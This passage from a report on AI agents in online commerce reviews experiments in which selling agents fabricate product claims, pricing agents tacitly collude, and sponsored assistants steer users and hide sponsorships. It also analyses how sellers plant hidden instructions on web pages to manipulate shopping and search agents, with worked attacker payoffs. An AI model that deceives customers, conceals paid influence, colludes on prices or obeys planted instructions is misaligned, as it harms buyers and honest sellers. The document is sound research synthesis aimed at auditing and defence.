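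The operator could disguise the agent as an ordinary browser, which might restore access for a while but would give the marketplace good reason to treat the operator as an attacker. A written agreement is safer, though the marketplace can set the terms or refuse. The operator could also send the agent to other shops, but it would need a way to recognise cloned shops.

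## Selling and pricing agents that mislead or collude

A selling agent writes listings or negotiates for a seller. A kettle maker that uses one for its listings will probably tell it to increase sales, and the agent can end up making false claims without being asked to. It can see which listings sell best, and if they name more features than the kettle maker's listing, it can add those features to that listing. Unless someone has mentioned accuracy, its instructions give it no reason to check whether the kettle has them.

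The usual honesty tests would probably miss a misleading listing, because they mostly check whether a model tells the truth to the person it is talking to. A selling agent talks to the firm that deployed it, and can accurately report to that firm that it added an automatic shut-off to the listing because rivals' listings had one. The shopping agents that read the listing, and the customers they shop for, never talk to the selling agent.

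### The Toolflation experiment

*Toolflation* measured this kind of harm in September 2026 using real data tools, which are programs that look up facts such as a product's price on Amazon or an account's follower count on Instagram. The researchers took ten popular tools for each platform from Apify, a public store. For each platform, they chose 30 products or accounts and 12 facts about each, which gave 360 questions. Before any selling began, they ran every tool on every product or account to find out which questions each tool could answer.

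On Amazon, the best tool answered 92 percent of the questions and four answered none, though all ten were presented as Amazon data tools. A buyer that picked one at random would get its answer 28 percent of the time.

Each tool had its own selling agent, which could rewrite the tool's description in each of 19 rounds. The agent saw the vendor's original description, a real example of the tool's output, every rival's current description, and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its one-sentence goal was to be selected more often in the next round. The prompt contained no suggestion to exaggerate and no instruction to be truthful.

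The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. They chose a tool for each question based only on the tools' descriptions. The researchers tried five models as sellers, and all ten sellers in a market used the same model.

They counted false claims in two ways. Let K be the facts that a description says its tool returns, E the facts in the example output that the selling agent saw, and D the facts that the tool returned for at least half of the 30 products or accounts. Then

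unsupported claims = |K \ E|

overclaimed facts = |K \ D|

where K \ E means everything in K that is missing from E, and the bars count the items. Unsupported claims measure honesty, because the agent had evidence in front of it that contradicted them. Overclaimed facts measure accuracy, whatever the agent knew. If a kettle's specification sheet gives 1.2 litres and the agent writes 1.7, the claim is unsupported. If the sheet itself wrongly gives 1.7, the agent has been honest, but the customer still gets a small kettle.

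All five models added claims that their tools didn't fulfil. On Amazon, the vendors' own descriptions contained an average of 0.4 overclaimed facts. The average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and to 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's final Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 unsupported claims, while no other model's averaged more than 0.8.

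With the other four models as sellers, the rate at which buyers got their answers never ended more than seven percentage points below its starting level, and in 11 of 16 markets it ended higher. The researchers found that more detailed descriptions helped buyers identify the capable tools. With Gemini as the seller, the rate fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent on Amazon, close to random choice, and from 77 percent to 40 percent on Instagram.

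The collapse happened because Gemini's selling agents copied the wording of the most popular descriptions, until six descriptions in one round opened with the same sentence. Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart, so for 61 to 79 percent of the questions they took the first one listed. The researchers shuffled the list each time, so this amounted to guessing.

One of the ten Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details that couldn't answer any of the 360 questions. From the fourth round, its Gemini agent described it as a tool for looking up products, and one of the buyers chose it up to 53 times a round. The agent twice went back to an accurate description, and both times the selections stopped until the agent copied the product tools' descriptions again.

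Even the milder exaggeration drew buyers away from the most capable Amazon tool, whose share of their choices fell from about 63 percent to 21 percent with DeepSeek's sellers. Buyers chose other capable tools instead, so they still got their answers and had no reason to complain. A firm with the best product could lose sales in the same way without any customer being worse off.

The researchers also used Gemini 3.8 Flash to count the claims, a possible weakness, but Claude Opus 5 agreed with it on 97 percent of the sampled Amazon judgments and 99 percent of the sampled Instagram ones. Several of the researchers work at Google or Google DeepMind, so they had no obvious commercial reason to single out a Google model.

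The market lacked several restraints that sellers face in a real shop. Every tool had the same price, and buyers saw no vendor names or usage figures. Buyers also kept no memory between questions, so they couldn't avoid a tool that had already failed them. A kettle seller who lies about capacity will eventually get returns and bad reviews. Amazon's listings show prices and ratings, so the shopping agent's suitable purchases are unlikely to fall as steeply as the Amazon figures imply, from 8,900 a month to about 3,000. New products with few reviews are closer to the experiment's conditions.

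### What the instructions change

The researchers reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with different instructions for the selling agents. One version added a request to describe only what the tool returns. Another said that the seller's revenue depended entirely on being selected. These are the averages for rounds five to nine, with Claude Code as the buyer:

| Selling agents | Instruction | Questions answered | Unsupported claims per description |
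|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Original | 41% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Honesty added | 94% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Revenue pressure | 30% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 92% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Honesty added | 93% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revenue pressure | 92% | 0.5 |

Adding one sentence nearly fixed the Gemini market, and neither change had much effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the firm that deploys the selling agent decides whether to include that sentence, and it may profit from leaving it out.

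Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market in which merchant agents could see their rivals' listings while writing their own. The researchers counted a claim as a fabrication only if it matched none of the product's true attributes, including attributes hidden from the agent. Under pressure to win, the agents fabricated at rates of 63 to 80 percent, depending on the model, despite an instruction to be honest. No wording of that instruction worked reliably across the models.

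Two differences between the experiments could explain the results. Yang and colleagues' agents were explicitly pressured to compete and saw only some of their product's attributes, so they could fill in the rest with appealing guesses. The Toolflation agents had a milder goal and saw a real example of their tool's output. A firm can copy the second set-up by giving its selling agent a full specification sheet, but it would still need to test whether this works with its own model.

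Yang and colleagues also tried penalizing lies. Customer complaints lowered a merchant's rating, which reduced its sales. After each drop in rating, a short note prompted the agent to consider what might have caused it. The agents then fabricated much less. Agents whose ratings never fell did not change their behavior, so the improvement seems to have depended on losing sales.

Instructing an agent to behave badly can also increase deception less than expected. *BazaarBench* reports one comparison, excluding GPT-5.4, in which adversarial instructions raised the share of transactions completed with an overstated or non-existent item only from 0.0 to 0.8 percent. Across the benchmark, the share of agreed deals that went through without any failure fell much further, from 30.7 to 21.7 percent, so an operator that counted only successful lies would have missed most of the damage.

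### What training on sales changes

Beyond instructing its agent, a firm can train it on the pitches that sold best. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this affects honesty in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for real Amazon electronics. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty customers, who said which pitch they preferred and why.

In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to reproduce the pitches that most customers chose. In the other, it also learned to predict the customers' reasons. The researchers compared each model with its untrained version to separate the effect of training from that of the prompt. They also report that the models made false claims despite instructions to stay truthful.

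One product was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model didn't mention what the case was made of. After the simpler training, the model mentioned "high-quality materials", and after the other method, it described soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

The paper's summary reports a 6.3 percent rise in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The simpler method raised Llama's win rate against its untrained version from 50 to 56.3 percent, and its rate of misleading pitches from 2.28 to 2.41 percent. The other method raised the win rate to 55.9 percent and the rate of misleading pitches to 2.60 percent, an increase from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 on 1,024 test products.

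Training raised Qwen's sales by about half a percentage point at most, but it also raised the rate of misleading pitches from 0.91 percent to 1.27 or 1.43 percent. The firm would have taken on a legal risk for almost no gain in sales.

El and Zou ran similar tests on election messages and social media posts. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The largest relative rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation went from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. In the tenth combination, training made Llama's posts more accurate.

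The gain in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. Most of the pitches contained no false claims, so this doesn't show that false claims persuaded them. The direction of the results is more convincing than their size, and the models are much smaller than those a large retailer would probably use.

### Competition without pressure to lie

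The effect of competition itself is harder to isolate. The Toolflation agents were told to get selected more often, though not to exaggerate, and every market had ten sellers. The experiment therefore can't show how many false claims an agent with the same goal would make if it had no rivals to copy.

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Petersson and colleagues (2026) studied a less scripted setting, Vending-Bench Arena, where models run competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year and can email one another. They examined 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models, and had not tried to provoke any of the models into misbehaving. Their classifier labelled 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, including some from every run.

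An agent that had received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, and the odds were 1.58 times as high when stock was low. At 1.65 times the odds, a 12.6 percent chance becomes about 19 percent. Li and colleagues present these as patterns rather than proven causes. Still, the patterns suggest that testing a selling agent only with honest partners and ample stock would make it look safer than it is.

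*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* offers a way to separate the effect of incentives from the effect of a model's ability. In each round of its simulated market, a seller's agent privately sets the quality of its goods and the quality it advertises, so any gap between them is a choice. Researchers can change the market's rules while keeping the same model to see whether the gap depends on incentives.

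### High prices without an agreement

A pricing agent can harm buyers even if every fact in the listing is true. One way is through tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level by watching and responding to one another, without any agreement.

The simulated market that Lee and Park used for their attacks on pricing agents shows how this can pay. With enough customers, each of its two firms earns $22.29 a round at the competitive price of about $1.47 and $33.75 at the monopoly price of about $1.92. A firm that drops its price from $1.92 to $1.66 while its rival stays put would earn about $41. If the rival then returns to the competitive price, both firms end up earning $22.29. Compared with staying at $1.92, the first firm gains about $7 once and loses about $11 in every later round, so a firm that expects this response has good reason not to cut its price.

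*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents in this market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw all the prices from the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. It could not contact the other agent and was not told that its rival was a computer.

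The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one set, they told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability. In the other, they told it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both. Profits came close to a monopolist's with the profitability wording, and the average price was $1.69 with the undercutting wording. Neither set mentions collusion, so a lawyer reviewing them would probably not object.

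Fish and colleagues retested the profitability wording with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.19. That profit is about 0.43 on Lee and Park's scale, where 0 is normal competition and 1 is monopoly.

### Why the agents kept prices up

The agents' notes suggest that they wanted to avoid price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned one, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set the price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average, and fell by about 4 cents when the sentence was about undercutting instead. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the two kinds of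 sentence had opposite effects.

In practice, the agents retaliated only mildly. With the profitability wording, when one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was about 1 cent lower. At that rate, a firm that cut its price by 26 cents would face an immediate response of less than 3 cents, and the cut would be profitable. The estimate is an average over ordinary rounds, so a large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger response.

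In another of the researchers' tests, an agent with the undercutting wording earned more than a competing agent with the profitability wording. This also suggests that undercutting is more profitable, and a firm that noticed this would have a reason to change its instructions. Prices would then fall, though in these experiments they stayed above the competitive level even when both agents had the undercutting wording.

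### When the high prices break down

High prices are harder to maintain with more firms. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports experiments in which two agents that cared about future profits charged about 22 percent more than the competitive price. With four agents the excess was 11 percent, and with five it was 3 percent. Three agents could reach higher prices than two, but took longer to do so.

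Differences between the agents also helped buyers. Prices were lower when one agent gave less weight to future profits than the other. Pairing a language model with Q-learning, an older method that learns prices by trial and error, prevented lasting coordination because the Q-learning program couldn't interpret the prices the language model set to signal cooperation.

These results suggest that collusion is less likely among ten independent kettle sellers than between the only two sellers of a spare part. If that part would cost $40 under competition, a 22 percent overcharge would add $8.80. A shopping agent couldn't avoid the extra cost by comparing the two listings, since both would be overpriced.

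Prices also depend on the choice of model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profitability wording again led to higher prices than the undercutting wording, but the near-monopoly prices seen with GPT-4 did not recur. Only about 5 percent of runs exceeded the monopoly price, and with the undercutting wording the average price was below the competitive level.

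The way a firm runs its agent can matter as much as the prompt. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) covers markets with identical products, where older learning programs often settle on competitive prices. Language-model agents kept prices high in some deployments, but in others prices drifted towards the competitive level. An auditor who checked only the prompt and the model's name could therefore approve a system that keeps prices high.

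Agents can also reduce competition without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products each firm would sell, and they divided the market between them. For example, one firm might sell most of the kettles and the other most of the toasters. A regulator looking for kettle prices that move together would miss this.

### What a firm or regulator can do

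Garra tested three remedies in the DeepSeek market. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting the damages a firm could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to that level. Adding a third firm that set its prices at random worked best, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. The damages would be harder to apply outside a simulation, because a court would have to estimate the competitive price.

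Field evidence on pricing software comes from older systems. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes research which found that German petrol stations' profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The experiments with language models all use simulated customers, so they don't show that such agents have raised prices in real shops. But Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing.

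A firm may not know that its pricing agent is keeping prices high, and it can't find out by asking the agent. When researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Before launch, a firm can test its agent in a simulated market where the competitive price is known, first against copies of the agent and then against other pricing programs, and measure how far above that price the agent's prices settle.

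## Assistants paid to steer their own users

Selling and pricing agents work openly for a seller. A shopping agent should work for the customer, but its operator may earn more when the customer buys from certain sellers. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes this conflict at online travel agencies. Their chat assistants condense a page of options into a sentence of advice, while hotels and airlines pay the agencies different commission rates.

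Suppose a shopping agent makes 10,000 purchases a month, and two of the ten sellers of each product pay its operator an extra $2 a sale. If the agent chose evenly, those two would make 2,000 of the sales, and the operator would collect an extra $4,000. Every additional 1,000 purchases the operator steered to them would bring in another $2,000. The operator wouldn't need to get past any filter, because it writes the agent's instructions and chooses the model. The operator's threat model should therefore include the operator itself as a possible adversary. The customer loses as much as if a seller had manipulated the agent.

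An AI system's owner and its users share some interests. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out that the owner has to satisfy users well enough to keep them. But this restrains the owner only if users can tell when it has steered them.

### Advertisements, rankings and persuasion

An operator can sell influence without changing the agent's advice. For example, it can place a labelled advertisement for a kettle in a box below the answer, where the customer can ignore it. The agent still recommends whichever kettle it would have recommended without the advertisement.

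When an advertiser pays for a higher ranking, the assistant moves the advertiser's kettle up the list without changing its description. The customer can still compare the kettles, but may not know why that one is listed higher.

When the persuasion happens inside the conversation, the assistant itself argues for the sponsored kettle, perhaps by praising it and raising doubts about the others. The customer has no separate advertisement to skip because the promotion is built into the advice.

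### The Princeton experiment

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared paid ranking with persuasion. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly chose one in five of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored", so readers unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

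| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

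Replacing the search page with a chat made no statistically clear difference. The share of readers who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the model was told to persuade them, and only 22.3 percent of those readers reported any bias. If the shopping agent's customers were as easy to sway, the two paying sellers' share would rise from 20 to about 61 percent, and the operator's monthly commissions would rise from $4,000 to about $12,240. But people spending their own money on a kettle may well be harder to sway.

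The effect of labels is uncertain. The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, but the standard errors are consistent with anything from no effect to a drop of about 12 points. The researchers also ran the labelled condition about two weeks after the unlabelled one. The model's replies were meant to persuade in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a label works on an advertisement placed beside independent advice.

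The models seldom invented facts, so an operator that checked its assistant only for false statements would find little wrong. The models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they often attached caveats to the others or described them flatly. These two ways of playing down the alternatives were the tactics most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book. The researchers didn't vary the tactics, so they can't be sure which ones caused the choices.

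It's also unclear how much the participants lost. When the researchers offered them $1 in place of the book, about a third kept the book, with no clear difference between conditions. After they learned which books were sponsored, a net 5 percent or so of those in the persuasion conditions switched to the cash. No book cost more than $10, and the participants weren't paying.

### When the sponsored product costs twice as much

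*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the loss to users more clearly. It tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site, with instructions that encouraged them to favour certain airlines but didn't require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsor's flight or a comparable one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time.

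In another test, the customer asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether a model that suggested a sponsor's flight instead disclosed the sponsorship. In a third, the customer was in financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. These are the results for five of the newer models:

| Model | Recommended the pricier flight | Hid the sponsorship when suggesting a sponsor's flight | Suggested a payday lender |
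|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | At least 60% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | At least 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | At least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of the five models tested to recommend the pricier flight or a payday lender, but the most likely to hide a sponsorship. An operator that chose a model based only on its recommendations would miss the concealment. The developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The paper's text and tables disagree in places. According to the text, Claude suggested the sponsor's flight to 28 percent of poorer customers, but the table gives 56 or 82 percent, depending on whether the model reasoned first.

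Telling a model to put the customer first didn't reliably stop it from favoring a sponsor. Even when instructed to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor's flight more than 90 percent of the time.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were following instructions and that the test isn't evidence that ChatGPT or any other product steers its users. That is a fair limit on the finding, but the test does show how little an operator would have to do to steer users, since a mild suggestion in text that customers never see was enough for most models.

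*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsor's flight 46.9 percent of the time. When the customer asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate fell to 1.0 percent. The table may have contributed little, because asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table cut the rate to 2.4 percent. Customers can protect themselves this way when a simple rule describes what they want, such as the cheapest 1.5-litre kettle, but no such rule identifies a good kettle.

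### What assistants carry now

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (16 January 2026) announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT for US users of the free version and of Go, an $8-a-month subscription. According to CMOtech, OpenAI promised to always offer a way to avoid advertisements, including an ad-free paid tier. By May, OpenAI was planning to extend the test to the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

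OpenAI says that advertising doesn't affect ChatGPT's answers. Campaign Asia's *OpenAI announces plans for ads in ChatGPT* quotes the company's statement that users need to trust that responses are "driven by what's objectively useful, never by advertising". Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) report in *Ads for Agents* that an independent audit found the ads below the response, separate from the generated text. This placement doesn't show that payment leaves the answer unchanged. The separation could become less visible, since OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* says the company will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT.

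Maier and colleagues note that by December 2025 Google had extended advertising in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, to eleven more countries. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app.

Sales commissions have changed more than once. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT chose which to show using factors that included price, quality, availability and whether each merchant had Instant Checkout enabled. PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales* reported that stores on Shopify would pay a 4 percent fee on these sales. That would be $1.60 on a $40 kettle. The Keyword reports that the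 fee went to OpenAI on top of Shopify's own charges, while Google charged nothing extra for sales through its assistants.

In March 2026 OpenAI began sending shoppers to the merchant's own site to pay. *Your Shopify Store Is Now Inside ChatGPT*, a post by the marketing agency Pasilobus, quotes Shopify as saying that stores pay "no transaction fees beyond standard processing rates" under this arrangement. Shopify's *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* says that stores' products are automatically accessible to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Without the 4 percent fee, OpenAI therefore has less reason to favour one Shopify store over another, unless the store buys advertising.

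An operator that sells no influence can still pass on someone else's advertisements if they appear in the results of outside tools, which many agents call through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly accessible tool servers in November 2026 and confirmed that 226 of them returned advertisements in their results. Only 9.3 percent of the 6,499 advertisements were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 64.9 percent of the links hid their destination.

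Even when an advertisement is labelled, the label reaches the agent as ordinary text, and the model may leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents were less likely to choose items labelled as sponsored, which gives a tool's owner a reason to omit the label. They propose attaching a separate label to each advertisement, which the app would show the user regardless of what the model writes.

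### Free access and independent advice

OpenAI defends advertising mainly by saying it lets more people use ChatGPT without paying or with fewer limits. The company also says it keeps conversations private from advertisers, the advertisements are becoming more relevant, and it has seen "no impact on consumer trust metrics". View from the Wing adds that Google depends on advertising but has not corrupted its flight search, although hotel booking sites do steer their customers.

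Critics reply that users have to trust that the answers are independent. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that labels on advertisements don't help users tell whether someone has subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* predicts that subtler formats will replace today's labelled boxes, because advertisements are most valuable when people don't recognise them. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* proposes holding AI agents to a fiduciary standard, a duty to act in the client's interest. It argues that if companies say their systems are too opaque to guarantee loyalty, that is a reason not to deploy them.

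Steady trust scores don't refute the critics, because users may not notice that they are being steered. In the Princeton experiment, most participants didn't notice, and they rated the chats as more satisfying than the search page even when the chats were steering them. The argument that advertising widens access is stronger, but it holds only if the advertising doesn't influence the answers. An audit of ChatGPT's advertisements using 91 simulated accounts found that lower-income users were more likely to see them, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. If advertising did begin to bias the answers, the people who gained free access would probably be harmed most.

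### What an outside auditor could measure

Liu writes that no one can currently measure whether a particular travel assistant favours options that pay more commission, or by how much. An auditor can already record where advertisements appear and whether they are labelled. To test the answers, the auditor could send the same requests from accounts with and without advertising, and count how often the assistant recommends an advertiser's product to each. Repeating the requests would show how much the answers vary by chance. A difference between the accounts could still have another cause, such as a better model on the paid tier.

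With the operator's cooperation, an auditor could run a much cleaner test. For each pair of matching kettles, the auditor would decide at random which seller pays the commission, then compare how often the agent buys from the paying seller and from the other. The auditor could express the difference in money using the price-equivalent described earlier. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as a rise from 10 to 12 percent in a seller's share, the auditor would need about 3,800 requests with the commission and as many without it.

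The auditor could also vary the prices, the commission and the customer's wealth. Wu and colleagues model the chance that an assistant recommends the sponsored product as

P = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The sponsored product costs cₛ, the other costs cₙ, w is the customer's wealth, and r is the commission rate. Fitting the formula to an assistant's choices gives β, the weight it puts on the customer's cost, and γ, the weight it puts on the operator's commission. α is its tendency to favour the sponsor regardless of the amounts.

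A γ near zero wouldn't prove that the assistant doesn't steer users. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, recommended the sponsor's flight to customers with $5,000 in 71 percent of trials, whether the commission was 1 percent or 20 percent. When the commission was 10 percent, it recommended that flight in 10 percent of trials for customers with $500 and 88 percent for those with $200,000. An auditor who posed only as a poor customer would have seen little steering.

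Persuasion changes the wording of answers, so an auditor who knows which products are sponsored can compare their descriptions with those of other products for length and number of caveats. In the Princeton experiment, these differences were close to zero when the model had no instruction to persuade. Auditors often use another model to grade thousands of answers, and the measured rate can depend on which model they use. On one set of 1,000 replies, Maier and colleagues got a sponsored-recommendation rate of 47 percent with GPT-4o as the grader and 71 percent with GPT-4o mini. An auditor should therefore name the grader and check a sample of its judgments by hand.

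## Working out who will attack, and ranking the threats

The shopping agent's map lists eight parties who could change what the agent buys, and an operator can't defend equally against all of them. To set priorities, the operator can estimate each party's expected profit from an attack, to judge who is likely to try, and its own expected loss, to judge which attempts would matter most.

### What an attack is worth to a seller

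A seller's expected profit from an attack is

purchases reached × rise in selection share × profit per sale − cost − chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a large seller has a product on all 10,000 shelves that the shopping agent reads in a month. It plans to plant an instruction that would raise its chance of selection by 2 percentage points. It earns $15 a sale, and writing the instruction costs $200. There is a 1 percent chance that the marketplace will catch it and close an account worth $50,000. With these invented figures, the expected profit is

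10,000 × 0.02 × $15 − $200 − 0.01 × $50,000 = $2,300

The attack would break even with a rise of about 0.47 percentage points. With a rise of 2 points, it would become unprofitable if the chance of detection exceeded 5.6 percent. Halving the attack's effect would still leave the seller an expected profit of $800, but raising the detection chance to 6 percent instead would leave an expected loss of $200. The seller pays the attack's $200 cost only once, so the same instruction is worth $2,500 in each later month that it keeps working.

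The kettle seller from earlier examples appears on only 400 shelves and earns $5 a sale. The same 2-point rise would bring it $40 a month, which doesn't justify spending $200. But many attacks cost less than that. The promotional plug-ins that Microsoft found are free, and *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) cites ranking experiments in which running the models cost about $15, $50 or $450, depending on the provider. A small seller also has less to lose. If the kettle seller's account is worth a year's profit, or $2,400, a 1 percent chance of losing it costs $24, and a free tool would leave the seller $16 ahead.

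The parties differ most in the penalty term. A fraudster has no account worth keeping, so only the cost of the attempt deters it. A seller who truthfully writes "best-seller" breaks no rule and faces no penalty, so if the phrase worked as well as the planted instruction, the large seller would make $2,800 from it. The operator should therefore expect to see persuasive wording far more often than planted instructions.

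The formula misses people who attack for other reasons, such as the Anthropic staff who enjoyed talking Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. It also assumes that whoever decides to attack would bear the penalty, which may not be true of an employee whose bonus depends on sales.

### Why sellers may all attack and all lose

Much of what an attacker gains comes from rivals' sales, so the rivals have a reason to respond. Suppose two sellers each decide whether to attack, and these are their monthly profits in thousands of dollars, with seller A's first:

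| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| A attacks | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A earns 8 by attacking and 5 by holding back. If B attacks, A earns 3 by attacking and 1 by holding back. Either way, A earns more by attacking, and B faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and earn 3, although each would have earned 5 if neither had attacked.

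The fall from 5 to 3 isn't automatic. The shopping agent buys one product from each shelf, so if all ten sellers use an equally effective trick, their shares return to about where they started and they lose only what the trick cost. They lose more if the agent starts declining to buy or if customers stop using it.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) argue in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that language models create this dilemma. They put up 50 web pages for invented products and news stories, added hidden instructions to some, and asked the AI search services Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. A lone attack raised the rate at which Bing recommended invented cameras from 34.0 percent to 59.4 percent. Bing recommended the real cameras they competed with, from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, 57.9 percent of the time.

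The researchers then varied how many of four competing pages carried an attack. A seller whose page had no attack would have gained by adding one, regardless of how many other pages already had one. But as attacks spread, products were recommended less often than when no page carried one. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when several pages carried attacks.

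In a related test, Claude 3 Opus chose between software tools that fetch news. It normally preferred a neutral tool that drew on several providers. A tool tied to one provider could reverse that preference if it came with extreme claims about its rivals, but when several tools came with such claims, Claude went back to the neutral one or chose none.

Nestaas and colleagues also found that attackers can reduce their risk of punishment by putting the instruction on a different page from the product. On Bing this worked at most 25 percent of the time, compared with 95 to 100 percent for an instruction on the product's own page. But in 80 percent of the successes, Bing's answer didn't mention the page that carried the instruction, and the seller could deny having written it. If a marketplace punished whoever benefited, rivals could also frame one another. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a paper on detecting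 manipulated listings, says platforms should aim to tie every intervention to a particular listing and reason, so that sellers can appeal.

The 2024 experiments are limited because the search requests named the researchers' own website, which a shopper wouldn't do, and the models are now old. Most of the search attacks also used planted instructions, which many newer models resist.

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested whether the dilemma also arises with marketing claims. They gave three models sets of ten skincare products with the same price, rating and ingredients. One product came from a well-known brand, such as CeraVe, and nine came from invented brands. They added made-up clinical evidence to the descriptions of some of the invented brands and kept the known brand's description neutral.

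| Invented brands making the claim | Known brand's share | Share of each brand making the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The last column shows the remaining recommendations divided equally among the brands making the claim. Invented brands that didn't make the claim received no recommendations in 1,414 trials. Once every invented brand made it, the claim no longer distinguished any of them, and the models usually recommended the familiar brand instead.

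Chu and Hou describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, but their figures don't show the brands losing by attacking together. The invented brands had no recommendations when nobody made the claim, so a 0.7 percent share leaves them no worse off, apart from the effort of writing the claim. The temptation to attack is still clear, and customers are left with nine false claims.

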